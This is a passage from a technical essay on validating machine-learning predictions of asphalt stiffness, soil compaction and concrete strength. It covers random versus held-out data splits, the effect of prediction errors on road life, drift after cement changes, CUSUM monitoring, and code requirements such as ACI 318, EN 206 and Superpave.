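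*Stiffness Moduli Modelling and Prediction in Four-Point Bending of Asphalt Mixtures* (Baldo, Rondinella and colleagues, 2023) reports all 99 average readings for two mixes, so readers can see how much a random split could help a model. At 20 °C, the first mix had a stiffness of 8,574 MPa at 8 Hz, 9,009 MPa at 10 Hz and 9,722 MPa at 15 Hz. If the 10 Hz reading is in the test set and the other two are in the training set, a straight line between those two on a logarithmic frequency scale gives about 8,980 MPa, an error of 0.3%.

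The result is very different if the whole second mix is in the test set and the estimates come from the first mix. At 20 °C and 10 Hz, the estimate of 9,009 MPa is 10% too high. At 0.1 Hz, which represents very slow traffic, the estimate of 3,001 MPa is 52% higher than the measured 1,975 MPa.

| Study | Rows | Independent materials | Division of the data | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues | 99 | 2 mixes | k-fold cross-validation | R² 0.997 |
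| Rondinella and colleagues | 560 | 9 mixes | Random, with five-fold cross-validation | R² just above 0.98 |
| Awed and colleagues | 1,128 | At most 47 mixes (47 specimens) | Random 70/30, balanced by temperature | R² 0.998 |
| Zeiada and colleagues | 3,720 | 50 mixes | 70/30, no grouping described | R² 0.95 |
| Benson and colleagues | 3,906 | 62 mixes | 80/20, no grouping described | Explained variance at least 0.99 |

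None of these studies reports testing its model on mixes left entirely out of training. Their scores are reasonable evidence that the models can fill gaps in a master curve when a laboratory has already tested the mix at some temperatures, but weak evidence for Level 2 or 3 design, where nobody has measured the mix.

Benson and colleagues' models were most accurate for asphalt containing tyre rubber, although this group had only 90 rows. The dataset averages 63 rows per mix, so those 90 rows probably came from one or two mixes. The models may have done well on this group simply because it had so few curves to learn.

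In the doctoral thesis *Characterising Asphalt Mixtures Using Improved Machine Learning Approaches by Optimizing Model Performance*, Jukte (2025) came closer to the test a designer needs by deriving prediction formulas from 201 distinct mixes and then checking them on an independent database. Recalibrating the formulas for each mix improved accuracy further, but a designer can do that only after measuring the mix. In *Prediction of the fundamental viscoelasticity of asphalt mixtures using ML algorithms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) predicted the parameters of each mix's master curve instead of separate readings. The natural unit of data is therefore the mix, and their sample was small, with only 20 mixes.

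### Why a high R² says little about stiffness

Temperature affects asphalt stiffness much more than most changes to the mix. In Baldo's data, stiffness had a correlation of −0.92 with temperature, so a linear fit on temperature alone explains about 85% of the variation in stiffness. The correlation between stiffness and the choice of mix was only −0.04. When Belhaj and colleagues fitted a regression to 62 mixes using mix properties but not test temperature, R² was only 0.47 to 0.65.

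In *A step toward a micromechanics-informed neural network for predicting asphalt mixture stiffness*, Anupam, Berangi and colleagues (2025) also left out temperature and frequency. They had 425 records from six Dutch road projects. While choosing their inputs, they repeated the random split with four seeds, and XGBoost's R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. If stiffness varied as much in the test sets as in the full data, these scores correspond to an RMSE of 8% to 12% of the mean stiffness.

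Zeiada and colleagues' top-rated model overall, an ensemble of decision trees, had a much higher R² of about 0.94 but probably larger percentage errors. The researchers took the logarithm of each stiffness and rescaled the results so that the softest reading was 0 and the stiffest, about 2,400 times as stiff, was 1. If the published mean absolute error of 0.03 is on that scale, it corresponds to a factor of about 1.26, or 26% for an overestimate.

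Errors in MPa can also mislead. Awed and colleagues report an RMSE of 220 MPa on stiffnesses from 15 to almost 19,000 MPa. An error of that size is trivial for cold asphalt but would be more than half the stiffness of a mix that softens to 400 MPa on a hot day. A developer should report percentage errors separately for each temperature.

Zeiada and colleagues also checked whether predicted stiffness rose and fell with each input as engineers expect. They argue that passing this check rules out overfitting and allows engineers to apply the models to other data. The check does help find bad models, since a Gaussian process had the highest R² but often failed it. However, a model can get every trend right and still predict stiffness 25% too high for a new mix. The plots for this check show stiffnesses of 4 to 13 million MPa, but the highest stiffness in the data was about 35,000 MPa, so the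 vertical scale is wrong.

### A 25% stiffness error and the life of a road

In this example, a road has 150 mm of asphalt on a uniform foundation with a stiffness of 100 MPa. A wheel applies 40 kN over a circle 270 mm across. The asphalt's real stiffness is 4,000 MPa, but a model predicts 5,000 MPa. The real value is close to the 4,005 MPa that Baldo and colleagues measured for one mix at 30 °C and 10 Hz. For simplicity, we assume that these conditions never change, that the layers cannot slide over each other and that both have a Poisson's ratio of 0.5.

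The Asphalt Institute, an American industry body, published this widely used fatigue function in the early 1980s:

N = 0.0796 × ε^(−3.291) × E^(−0.854)

where ε is the stretching strain at the bottom of the asphalt and E is the asphalt's stiffness in pounds per square inch (4,000 MPa is about 580,000 psi). A two-layer elastic calculation supplies the strain.

| | Real asphalt | Asphalt as predicted |
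|---|---|---|
| Stiffness (MPa) | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Strain at the bottom (millionths) | 222 | 187 |
| Passes before fatigue cracking (millions) | 1.01 | 1.46 |

The 25% overestimate of stiffness lowers the calculated strain by 16% and raises the predicted life by 44%. A road designed for 1.46 million passes would reach its cracking limit after about 1 million. To last as long as predicted, it would need about 163 mm of asphalt instead of 150 mm.

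In this calculation, the lower strain alone would raise the predicted life by 75%, but the function also assumes that stiffer asphalt cracks sooner at a given strain, which shortens that increased life by 17%. The original national calibration of the American design guide used larger exponents, 3.949 for strain and 1.281 for stiffness, and gives almost the same result, a life 47% too long.

How much the two effects cancel depends on the road. If strain is proportional to E^(−a), predicted life is proportional to E^(3.291a − 0.854). In the example, a is 0.76. With 50 mm of asphalt on the same foundation, a falls to 0.51 and the predicted life is only 20% too long. The two effects cancel completely at a = 0.26, and below that, overestimating stiffness makes the predicted life too short.

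In the original design guide, no such cancellation occurs for rutting in the asphalt, because predicted rut depth is proportional to vertical strain. If the stress stays the same, a 25% overestimate of stiffness reduces both the strain and the predicted rut depth by 20%.

Errors can also cancel out across roads. If a predictor is 25% too high for half of an agency's mixes and 25% too low for the rest, the predicted lives of roads like the one above are about 1.44 and 0.62 times the real ones. The average ratio is 1.03, so the agency's overall forecast looks accurate, but half its roads crack early and the other half cost more than necessary.

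### How local calibration can hide a bias

Agencies often adjust the design functions until predicted cracking matches what they see on their own roads. Suppose an agency's predictor overestimates stiffness by 25% for every mix, and its roads all resemble the example. The agency finds that the roads crack earlier than predicted and multiplies all predicted lives by 1/1.44, or 0.69. The predicted lives then match the observed ones, but every stiffness in the database is still 25% too high.

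The correction factor of 0.69 works only while the predictor keeps the same bias and the roads stay similar. If a designer enters a correct laboratory stiffness for the next project, the factor makes the predicted life 31% too short. For a road with 50 mm of asphalt, the biased stiffness makes the predicted life only 20% too long, so applying the factor makes it 17% too short. If the predictor overestimates stiffness by 50% for a new binder, the predicted life is still about 35% too long after the correction.

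An agency that changes its stiffness predictor should therefore repeat the calibration, even if the new predictor is more accurate. It should also measure the stiffness of some mixes in the laboratory (Level 1), because comparing predicted and observed cracking can't by itself separate an error in stiffness from an error in the fatigue function.

### The compaction margin in earthworks

The stiffness of the foundation also affects the asphalt's life. If poor compaction left the foundation in the example with a stiffness of 80 MPa instead of 100 MPa, the strain in the real asphalt would rise from 222 to 234 millionths, and its life would fall by 16%. The contractor controls this risk by compacting the soil to a fixed percentage of its maximum dry density, usually 95%. An error in the maximum dry density shifts the target by the same percentage.

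The soil model of Youwai and colleagues has an average error of 0.066 Mg/m³, even under a random split. This is about 3.5% of the median density, so the error could use up most of the 5% margin.

| Error in the predicted maximum (Mg/m³) | Predicted maximum (Mg/m³) | 95% target (Mg/m³) | Target as a share of the real maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.066 too low (average, random split) | 1.834 | 1.742 | 92% |
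| 0.116 too low (average, new data source) | 1.784 | 1.695 | 89% |
| 0.268 too low (average for the worst group) | 1.632 | 1.550 | 82% |
| 0.066 too high | 1.966 | 1.868 | 98% |
| 0.268 too high | 2.168 | 2.060 | 108% |

Overestimating the maximum density is expensive, but the error is usually noticed because the rollers struggle to reach the target. If the model underestimates it, loose fill passes the compaction check. Assuming normally distributed errors and the model's random-split RMSE of 0.091 Mg/m³, a contractor who just met the target would have compacted this soil to less than 92% of its real maximum density about one time in four.

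Errors in predicted optimum water content are as skewed between groups as those for density. The mean absolute error was 1.73 percentage points for the median group and 11.0 for the worst, so an average error understates the risk for a project in a poorly predicted group.

This is why Youwai and colleagues limit the model to screening, where a Proctor test corrects a wrong prediction before any fill goes down.

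### Comparing the model with the formula it would replace

For choosing which soil to test first, the alternative to a machine-learning model is often a simple formula. Youwai and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for equations that fit the data, to find one for maximum dry density in Mg/m³:

1.969 + 0.0100 Gs²/(P + I) − 0.3285F − 0.8985P + 0.003285 ln(energy ratio)

Here Gs is the specific gravity, P the plastic limit, I the plasticity index and F the fines content, the last three as decimals. The energy ratio is the compaction effort relative to that of the standard test. For a soil with Gs = 2.68, P = 0.18, I = 0.15 and F = 0.45 at standard effort, the formula gives 1.88 Mg/m³ and the phase relation described earlier then gives an optimum water content of 13.1%, both of which an engineer can check by hand.

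The researchers compared the formula with boosted trees on the same 2,720 records.

| Folds | Density R², formula | Density R², boosted trees | Water-content R², formula | Water-content R², boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.782 |
| Grouped | 0.676 | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.661 |
| Source held out | 0.579 | 0.590 | 0.606 | 0.548 |

The trees' advantage in predicting density shrinks from 0.11 under random folds to 0.01 on a new source, where the formula predicts water content better. The comparison slightly favours the formula, because the search that chose its form had seen data from every source. But a separate test on 1,976 soils from the American pavement programme supports the same conclusion, with ordinary linear regression reaching a grouped R² of 0.732 for density, compared with 0.713 for boosted trees.

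The formula seriously underestimates the effect of compaction effort. Moving from standard to modified compaction raises the predicted density by only 0.005 Mg/m³. The real effect must be far larger, because boosted trees without an energy input had an average error of 0.162 Mg/m³ on modified-effort soils. The researchers kept the energy term because they thought omitting it would be unsound, but its coefficient is too small to make much difference. An engineer should use the formula only for standard compaction.

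Comparisons between machine-learning asphalt models and Witczak's formula need the same care. Rondinella and colleagues found that two machine-learning models beat two versions of the formula on every measure of error. But the models had trained on readings from the nine mixes used in the comparison, while the formula's coefficients came from other mixes. A fairer test would withhold whole mixes from training, refit the formula to the remaining ones and compare both sets of predictions with measurements of the withheld mixes. Running each predicted master curve through the pavement calculation would then show the difference in years of road life, which matters more to a designer than a difference in R².

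## From laboratory specimens to site production

A design value describes material that a plant has not yet made. A model can closely match test results from laboratory specimens and still be wrong about that material, because a plant can't control weighing, mixing and delivery as closely as a laboratory does. The plant's raw materials also change while the recorded mix design stays the same.

### From the laboratory to the truck and the structure

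In an earlier example, a concrete reached 39 MPa at a water–binder ratio of 0.50 and lost about 12% of its strength for each 0.05 increase in that ratio. Suppose it contains 180 kg of water and 360 kg of binder per cubic metre. If a driver adds 10 litres of water per cubic metre to loosen a stiff load, the strength falls to about 36 MPa. If the plant weighs out 5% too little binder, the strength falls by nearly as much. Hot weather and long journeys stiffen concrete, which makes added water more likely. On the American project that Islam and colleagues studied, the time from batching to placement ranged from 5 to 118 minutes and the concrete's temperature from 10 to 36 °C.

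Cylinders can reveal these faults if the technician takes the sample after the driver adds the water, but they can't reveal what happens to the concrete afterwards. Technicians on that project compacted the cylinders by hand, stored them at 16 to 27 °C for 12 to 24 hours and then moved them to a moist curing room. Meanwhile, workers might have vibrated a wall poorly or let a slab dry out in the sun. Design safety factors allow for ordinary differences between cylinder and structure, but a model trained on cylinders gives no information about workmanship. Asphalt in a road can also differ from the laboratory specimen, because rollers don't always leave the same air voids.

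### Two studies from 2019

Young, Hall and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of laboratory and site concrete. They fitted four types of model to more than 10,000 strength results from job sites and to Yeh's laboratory data. The models explained much more of the variation in the laboratory data than in the site data, where all four performed about equally well. One possible reason is that the site records lacked information that no algorithm could recover. The concretes also differed, since only the laboratory ones included slag.

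*A Comparison of Machine Learning Methods for Predicting the Compressive Strength* (DeRousseau, Laftchiev and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a laboratory-trained model works on site concrete. The site data were 1,681 mixes from Colorado's transportation department. The laboratory data were 311 of Yeh's records, chosen to leave out concretes with slag and results from before 28 days. A random forest was the best model for both datasets, with an R² of 0.80 on held-out laboratory records and 0.51 on held-out site mixes.

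| How the site strengths were predicted | RMSE on site concrete |
|---|---|
| Random forest trained on laboratory data | 1,655 psi (11.4 MPa) |
| Mean site strength for every mix (implied by the scores) | about 1,040 psi (7.2 MPa) |
| Random forest trained on 90% laboratory and 10% site data | about 940 psi (6.5 MPa) |
| Random forest trained on site data | 730 psi (5.0 MPa) |

The site-trained model is better than its R² of 0.51 suggests, because the same RMSE of 5.0 MPa would give an R² of about 0.90 on Yeh's complete table, where strengths vary more than twice as much. But the forest's RMSE was only about 9% lower than linear regression's, which again suggests that important inputs were missing.

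The laboratory-trained model did much worse than guessing the mean and tended to predict too high. DeRousseau and colleagues attribute this to ideal curing in the laboratory. That explanation works only if the Colorado specimens were cured under site conditions, but acceptance cylinders normally get standard curing. Air content may matter more. The site mixes averaged 6.6% air, but Yeh's table has no air column, so the model had no data on it. By a common rule of thumb, each percentage point of air lowers strength by about 5%. If Yeh's concretes contained 2% air, the extra air would make the site concretes about 20% weaker. The laboratory records may also have included specimens older than 28 days, which would raise the predictions further.

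Replacing 10% of the training data with site results cut the RMSE by 43%. If the researchers kept all 311 laboratory records, that took only about 35 site mixes. However, using the average of those 35 results as the prediction for every other mix would give an RMSE of about 7.3 MPa, so adding the laboratory data and the model reduced the error by less than 1 MPa. The researchers also drew equal numbers of mixes from each fifth of the site strengths, which a plant can't do before it has tested the mixes.

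### Production data since 2025

Recent production datasets are larger and include more site readings. Islam and colleagues used roughly 70,000 results from May 2021 to May 2025, and their best model reached an R² of 0.90 at 28 days. However, the model used fracture type as an input. The researchers also split the records randomly, so they did not test the model on a season later than those in its training data.

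The average error also doesn't show some large misses. The best model's mean absolute error was 143 psi (1.0 MPa), while the linear model's was 654 psi, with an R² of 0.61. Since RMSE can't be smaller than mean absolute error, these scores imply an RMSE of at least 2.2 MPa for the best model, compared with about 1.2 MPa if its errors were normally distributed. Most predictions were therefore very close, but some were far off, which matters because quality control is meant to find unusual batches.

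Etim and colleagues reached an R² of 0.75 on British ready-mixed concrete with a model that covered all curing ages together, so their result isn't directly comparable with the 0.51 from Colorado. Neither result shows how accuracy changes when a plant's materials change.

### A new cement with the same label

Concept drift is the concept shift described earlier when it occurs while a model is in use. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) gives the example of a factory where a new raw-material supplier led to higher loads on a machine. Concrete plants face the same risk whenever they change their cement or fly ash.

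European cements have a strength class, such as 42.5, based on tests of standard mortar specimens. *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (Ghorayeb, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27 years of cement tests from one laboratory. The 185 Portland cements in class 42.5 had 28-day strengths from 35.5 to 66.1 MPa, with a mean of 55.5 MPa and a standard deviation of 4.1 MPa.

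If a plant replaces an average class 42.5 cement with one that is about 7% (one standard deviation) weaker, and the concrete weakens in proportion, a 40 MPa mix falls to about 37 MPa. The cement content, strength class, water content and slump can all stay the same, so the model still predicts 40 MPa.

Fly ash can cause the same problem. The project studied by Islam and colleagues used Class F ash in some periods and Class C, which usually contains more calcium, in others. The material code the model received identified the plant, concrete class, cement type and percentage of ash, but apparently not the class of ash, so a switch between the two could leave the code unchanged.

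Adding the cement's chemistry and fineness to the inputs would only partly help. When Ghorayeb and colleagues predicted the strength of cements from producers not in the training data, the mean absolute error was about 3 MPa, not much less than the change in cement strength in this example. Even in cross-validation that included every producer, the linear models' largest errors were 9 to 12 MPa. The researchers suspect that the errors come from properties that routine tests don't measure, such as the form of the sulfate and the crystal structure of the aluminate.

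Mixes with cement substitutes may be more sensitive to a change of cement source. *Concrete compressive strength variation due to cement source change* (2019) reports that, after such a change, the strength of these mixes varied more and was generally harder to predict than that of other mixes.

Drift can also happen slowly across an industry. Simó, Kiss and Puskás (2026) note in *The use of AI in the probability of achieving concrete quality* that Romania's standard for estimating concrete strength from non-destructive tests relies mainly on calibrations with Portland-cement concretes. As plants adopt blended cements, those calibrations may become less accurate even though the formula hasn't changed.

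### How many tests reveal a 3 MPa drop

Suppose the plant compares each tested batch with its prediction. Before the cement changes, the errors (predicted minus measured) average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 MPa. Afterwards they average 3 MPa. For a single check with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding the drop, the number of tested batches is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 4²/3² = 11

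That calculation assumes that the plant knows when the cement changed and checks only once. A plant that repeats the check after every result will soon have false alarms. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by adding up the evidence as it arrives:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + error − 1.5)

The 1.5 MPa is half the 3 MPa drop the plant wants to detect. Errors of 5, −1, 4 and 7 MPa would take the sum from 0 to 3.5, then to 1, 3.5 and 9 MPa. If the alarm is set at 20 MPa, a false alarm occurs on average once in about 340 tested batches, and a 3 MPa drop triggers the alarm after about 13 batches. A chart that reacts only to single errors above 12 MPa would take about 80 batches to detect the same drop.

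Control charts are already widespread in both ready-mixed and precast concrete production, according to BSI's *Use of control charts in the production of concrete*. The corresponding European report (CEN, 2013) covers CUSUM charts for the average strength, the standard deviation and the correlation that plants use to predict later strength from early tests. Charting a machine-learning model's errors extends the same practice.

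Interval coverage reveals this kind of drift much more slowly than the average error does. With a standard deviation of 4 MPa, a 95% interval is about ±7.8 MPa, and a 3 MPa drop lowers its coverage only to 88%. A single check needs roughly 100 tests to detect that change, compared with 11 for the average error. Coverage is still worth charting because it can reveal an increase in scatter that leaves the average unchanged, for example when a plant's scales become erratic.

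If software converts a prediction interval into a probability of meeting the specification, that probability should be checked separately. Volkov and colleagues describe such a score for steel. It assumes normally distributed errors, and they say it needs to be validated against actual passes and failures before it is used for qualification. In the concrete example, a prediction of 40 MPa gives an 89% chance of exceeding 35 MPa. After the cement changes, the software still shows 89% for the same prediction, but the real chance is 69%.

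### A monitoring scheme

1. Test a fixed share of batches, chosen at random and spread over the plants, mixes and days of production. Do this even when the predictions look good.
2. Record every change of cement, ash, aggregate and admixture source, including details that the model doesn't use. Test extra batches after each change.
3. Chart the signed errors with a CUSUM for each group of similar mixes, and chart interval coverage alongside.
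4. Write down the alarm limits in advance. When a chart crosses one, stop using the predictions for the affected mixes and return to the full rate of testing that applied before the model.
5. Trace the batches made since the likely start of the problem, since many will already be in a structure.
6. Treat a corrected or retrained model as a new one, and confirm it on batches that played no part in the correction.

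The plant should select batches at random in the first step. If it tests only batches that the model predicts will be weak, it will rarely find a weak batch that the model rated as strong. The batches should also come from different days, because ten trucks from one morning share the same cement delivery and weather.

Retraining a model by adding a few new results to a large old dataset may barely change its predictions. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 results with the old cement and the plant adds 40 with the new one. If no input distinguishes the two cements, a model that averages all the results corrects only about 0.1 MPa of the 3 MPa error. The developer has to add the cement source as an input, give the new results more weight or drop the old ones.

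Confirming the corrected model takes longer than finding the fault. If the correction has worked and the standard deviation is still 4 MPa, it takes about 61 further batches to show that the average error is back within ±1.5 MPa, using the earlier formula for average bias. These batches should cover several cement deliveries, or the test may confirm the model for only one delivery.

### Fewer tests, slower warnings

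A trusted model saves money by reducing testing, but those tests also provide the evidence that the model still works. Suppose a plant makes 20 batches of a mix each working day. The alarm needs about 13 tested batches on average to trigger, and the plant makes another 400 batches during the 20 working days before the last of those 13 reaches 28 days.

| Share of batches tested | Batches made while collecting 13 tests | Weaker batches made before the alarm |
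|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | about 410 |
| 10% | 130 | about 530 |
| 2% | 650 | about 1,050 |
| 1% | 1,300 | about 1,700 |

Cutting the share from 100% to 10% adds fairly little delay, because most of the wait is for the concrete to harden. Cutting it from 10% to 1% more than triples the number of weaker batches. Tests at 7 days would shorten the wait, but they could miss a problem with slow-reacting fly ash that appears only later.

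*Efficient machine learning for strength prediction of ready-mix concrete production (prolonged mixing)* (2026) goes further and suggests that a standard could adopt such algorithms and exclude traditional testing. Without tests, a plant couldn't chart prediction errors, so the weaker cement could go unnoticed. The plant would also have no results from new materials for retraining the model. If it had closed its laboratory or let its technicians go, it couldn't quickly return to full testing after an alarm.

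A plant can instead choose the testing share from the number of weaker batches, B, that it could tolerate before an average alarm:

share = 13/(B − 400)

If B is 800, the plant should test about 3% of batches. This figure is based on the average delay, so some drops will take longer to detect, and a cautious plant would test more. If B is below 400, 28-day tests alone are not enough even if the plant tests every batch, and it needs an earlier check, such as testing each new cement delivery before using it.

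## What codes, regulators and professional duties require

A plant may calculate that it could safely test only 3% of its batches, but it still needs permission to do so, because codes and project specifications set how a material's properties must be demonstrated. Most of these rules rely on physical tests. Several already allow limited prediction, and the conditions they set indicate the standard a machine-learning model would have to meet.

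### The American route for concrete

ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's building code, leaves the details of mix approval to a companion specification, ACI 301. *Concrete Mix Design Code Compliance Criteria*, a note from the engineering firm F&R, connects section 26.4.3 of the 2019 code to Article 4.2.3 of ACI 301. Under that article, the producer sets a required average strength, f′cr, and then documents that the proposed mix will reach it.

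NRMCA's *Guide to Improving Specifications for Ready Mixed Concrete* (2026) explains both steps under the 2025 code. If the producer has test results for a similar concrete, their standard deviation s determines the margin. The results must span at least 45 days and be no more than 24 months old, and the similar concrete's specified strength must be within 1,000 psi (6.9 MPa) of the new one. For specified strengths up to about 35 MPa, ACI 301 sets f′cr as the larger of

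f′c + 1.34s and f′c + 2.33s − 3.5 MPa

For a specified strength f′c of 30 MPa and a standard deviation s of 3.5 MPa, both formulas give a required average strength of 34.7 MPa. A producer without strength test records has to add a fixed 8.3 MPa to f′c, which raises the required average to 38.3 MPa. A surrogate model that uses only the recipe can't supply s, because s measures how much strength varies between deliveries of the same recipe.

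For the second step, the producer can submit at least ten consecutive field tests of the proposed class of concrete, or results from three or more laboratory trial mixtures with different water or binder contents. A production batch of at least 3 cubic yards (2.3 m³) is also acceptable. The 2025 code requires trial-mixture data to come from the previous 24 months.

The producer may interpolate between the trial mixtures and submit a mixture that nobody has cast, which amounts to using a very small surrogate model. In the earlier example, concretes with water–binder ratios of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 reached 44, 39 and 34 MPa. Linear interpolation gives 34.7 MPa at a ratio of about 0.54 and 38.3 MPa at about 0.51. With 180 kg of water per cubic metre, these mixtures need about 331 and 355 kg of binder, so a producer with a good production record needs about 24 kg less binder per cubic metre.

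This interpolation is much safer than most of the predictions described so far. The producer has recently tested the same ingredients, only one quantity changes, and the answer lies between two measured strengths. A model trained on other laboratories' concretes has none of these advantages. The producer can still use such a model to choose which three mixtures to cast, since the rule doesn't restrict where a recipe comes from. But the American Concrete Institute advises that the producer must submit test records with the proportions, so a prediction alone isn't enough.

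Acceptance of delivered concrete depends on the two strength rules described at the start, and NRMCA's *Acceptance Testing* defines each result as the average of two cylinders of the same age. Even cylinders don't count toward acceptance if they cured beside the structure instead of under standard conditions, according to NRMCA's *FAQ Concrete Materials* (2024). For estimating the strength of concrete in place, however, the same document lists maturity methods, which combine the concrete's temperature history with a correlation established in advance. A contractor can use such an estimate to decide, for example, when to tension the steel in a slab. In American practice, contractors can therefore use a calibrated prediction to time the work, but delivered concrete is still accepted or rejected on cylinder tests.

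An engineer designing a new building specifies the concrete's compressive strength, f′c, and the producer has to achieve it. Other design inputs are predicted. ACI 318 lets engineers estimate the stiffness of ordinary concrete as 4,700√f′c, or about 25,700 MPa for a 30 MPa concrete, although according to its commentary, measured values typically range from 80% to 120% of the estimate. The code has no equivalent clause for a machine-learning model that predicts, for example, the strength of a headed stud. The model's developer could use section 1.10, which lets the sponsor of an unconventional design method present supporting data to the building official.

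### European conformity rules

CEN's *EN 206-2* (2026) covers conformity assessment and, with two companion parts, replaces the 2013 European standard. National standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it. According to a note in the standard, the relevant properties are those measured by standardised tests, and the properties of the concrete in the structure may differ.

Until a plant has 35 results, the average of every three consecutive results must be at least 4 MPa above the characteristic strength f_ck. Once it has collected 35 within 12 months, it may use a statistical rule based on at least 15 results:

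average strength ≥ f_ck + 1.48σ

where σ is the standard deviation of its production. For a characteristic strength of 35 MPa, a plant with a σ of 2 MPa needs an average of 38.0 MPa, and one with a σ of 4 MPa needs 40.9 MPa.

Plants may also use control charts if the charts limit the average outgoing quality to 5%. This is the share of production below f_ck multiplied by the chance that the rule accepts production of that quality. If 10% of a plant's concrete is too weak and the rule accepts such production 40% of the time, the average outgoing quality is 4%. A surrogate that uses only the recipe would fail this requirement because it can't detect poor batching. It always accepts the concrete, so the average outgoing quality equals the share that is too weak, even when that share is 10% or 30%.

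The European system does use predictive relationships in two places. Plants may include early strength results in control charts so that they can respond faster. A model that predicts 28-day strength from a 7-day test would fit there more easily than one that uses no measurements from the batch. Plants may also assess several mixes together as a concrete family. EN 206-1, which SIST (2026) publishes as a Slovenian standard, defines a family as compositions with a reliable, documented relationship between their relevant properties. In both cases the plant still has to test its concrete, and the relationship helps it interpret the results.

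A new European mix also needs an initial type test, which EN 206-1 describes in a mandatory annex. The 2013 edition waived new initial tests for compositions interpolated between known ones, and for extrapolations of up to 5 MPa in strength. A producer should check clause 9.5 and Annex A of the new edition before relying on either exemption.

The number of tests depends partly on the concrete's strength and its use. Luxembourg's rules under the previous standard require the contractor to take at least three samples per 300 m³ or per three days of concreting, whichever gives more samples, for classes C30/37 to C50/60 (ILNAS, 2023). For C55/67 and above, the volume falls to 150 m³ and the period to two days. A 3,000 m³ job in C30/37 would need at least 30 cubes. If each truck carries 8 m³, that is about one truck in twelve, so engineers already accept most loads without testing their strength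 on site.

### Trial batches and asphalt approval

American highway agencies differ in how readily they accept past experience in place of a new trial. CP Tech Center's *2026 Spring NCC State Reports on Trial Batching and Field Trial Placements* (2026) collects state agencies' practices for concrete. Florida requires trial batches for new mix designs but allows exceptions when a producer substitutes materials. Georgia requires them for bridge concretes outside its standard specification. Illinois may ask for one when a district lacks experience or historical test data for the materials, or doubts that the mix will be strong or workable enough. A machine-learning prediction could give an Illinois engineer a reason to ask for a trial, but a favourable prediction is not historical test data.

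Most American states base approval of asphalt mixes on the Superpave method, set out in two standards from AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. Under AASHTO R 35, a laboratory compares trial aggregate blends, compacts the chosen blend at four or more binder contents and selects the content that leaves about 4% air voids. AASHTO M 323 requires conditioned specimens to keep at least 80% of their tensile strength in a test for moisture damage. Some agencies add cracking and rutting tests. The contractor then submits the recipe, known as the job mix formula, for approval.

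After approving an asphalt mix design, an agency must still decide whether to accept the asphalt that the plant delivers. On federally funded National Highway System projects, federal regulation 23 CFR 637 lets the agency use the contractor's test results in that decision only if independent samples verify them. A contractor who offered predictions instead would have no test results for the agency to verify. Pavement design is more permissive, since designers can use estimated stiffness at the lower input levels if the agency approves the predictor.

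| Rules | Can a prediction propose a mix? | Can it supply a design input? | Can it replace a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI 318 and ACI 301 | Yes, but field or trial results must support it | Strength is specified; code formulas estimate some other properties | No for acceptance; interpolation between trial mixtures is allowed |
| EN 206 | Yes, with an initial type test | The designer specifies a strength class | No; early tests and concrete families help interpret results |
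| Superpave and US federal rules | Yes, with a laboratory mix design | Yes, at lower input levels if the agency agrees | No |

Standards for existing structures offer the closest precedent for using an indirect estimate of strength. A rebound hammer measures how far a spring-driven weight bounces off hardened concrete. iTeh's *CEN/TC 104/SC 1* lists a European method for this test, with a note that the method isn't intended as an alternative to the crushing test. BSI's *Assessment of in situ compressive strength in structures and precast concrete components* covers the use of hammer readings once the engineer has established how they relate to core strength for the particular concrete. A general correlation from other structures is not enough, even though the hammer tests the concrete itself and a model that predicts strength from the mix recipe does not.

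### Matching the evidence to the consequences

Other branches of engineering have general standards for deciding how much evidence a model needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes several, including V&V 10 for solid mechanics and V&V 40 for medical devices. V&V 40 starts from the model's context of use, then rates the risk of using the model by how much it influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the validation should be.

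A model that ranks ten fly ashes for testing has little influence on the final choice, because engineers base that choice on the test results. If an engineer uses the same model to set the strength of a bridge column and nobody tests the concrete, the model has a lot of influence and an error could have serious consequences. Testing the concrete wouldn't make a collapse less serious, but it would reduce the model's influence and therefore the amount of evidence needed to justify using it.

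NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) follows similar reasoning. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a summary by the software company Validas, it has 43 mandatory requirements and a framework for adjusting them to risk. The standard grades evidence from 0 (insufficient) to 4. For validation, level 4 means that all the model's outputs compare favourably with data from the real system over its full operating range. Few of the concrete models described here would come close, because developers have rarely tested them across every material the models accept as input.

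An engineer still can't tell from a high grade whether an error of 5 MPa is acceptable. ESRD, another software company, describes the NASA scores as ordinal, so level 4 doesn't mean twice the accuracy of level 2. The standard also emphasizes disclosure. In guidance on an earlier edition, NASA notes that several requirements call only for documentation, and that a team that did no checks must clearly say so. That rule would be useful for concrete models, because readers often can't tell from published reports whether the developer held out whole mixes.

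These standards are beginning to cover machine learning. NASA (2026) has revised its guidance handbook for NASA-STD-7009B, adding advice on applying the standard to AI models and an appendix on statements of intended use. ASME's VVUQ 70 subcommittee is working on a credibility framework specifically for machine-learning models. A conference abstract on that work, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, describes the difficulty of making one framework cover a vast range of applications and still be useful in each.

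Early applications come from aerodynamics. *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (Kirsch, Fathi and Rider, 2024) assesses a surrogate for airflow around a standard wing section, and *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application* addresses a similar problem. These surrogates replace computationally demanding simulations, so a developer who doubts a prediction can run the simulation, whereas the equivalent check for concrete requires a laboratory test and takes 28 days.

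None of this is binding on an ordinary building or road project unless the client writes it into the contract. A highway agency could still use the method by asking every developer for a statement of use, a risk rating and a list of the checks that were not done.

### Who answers for a signed prediction

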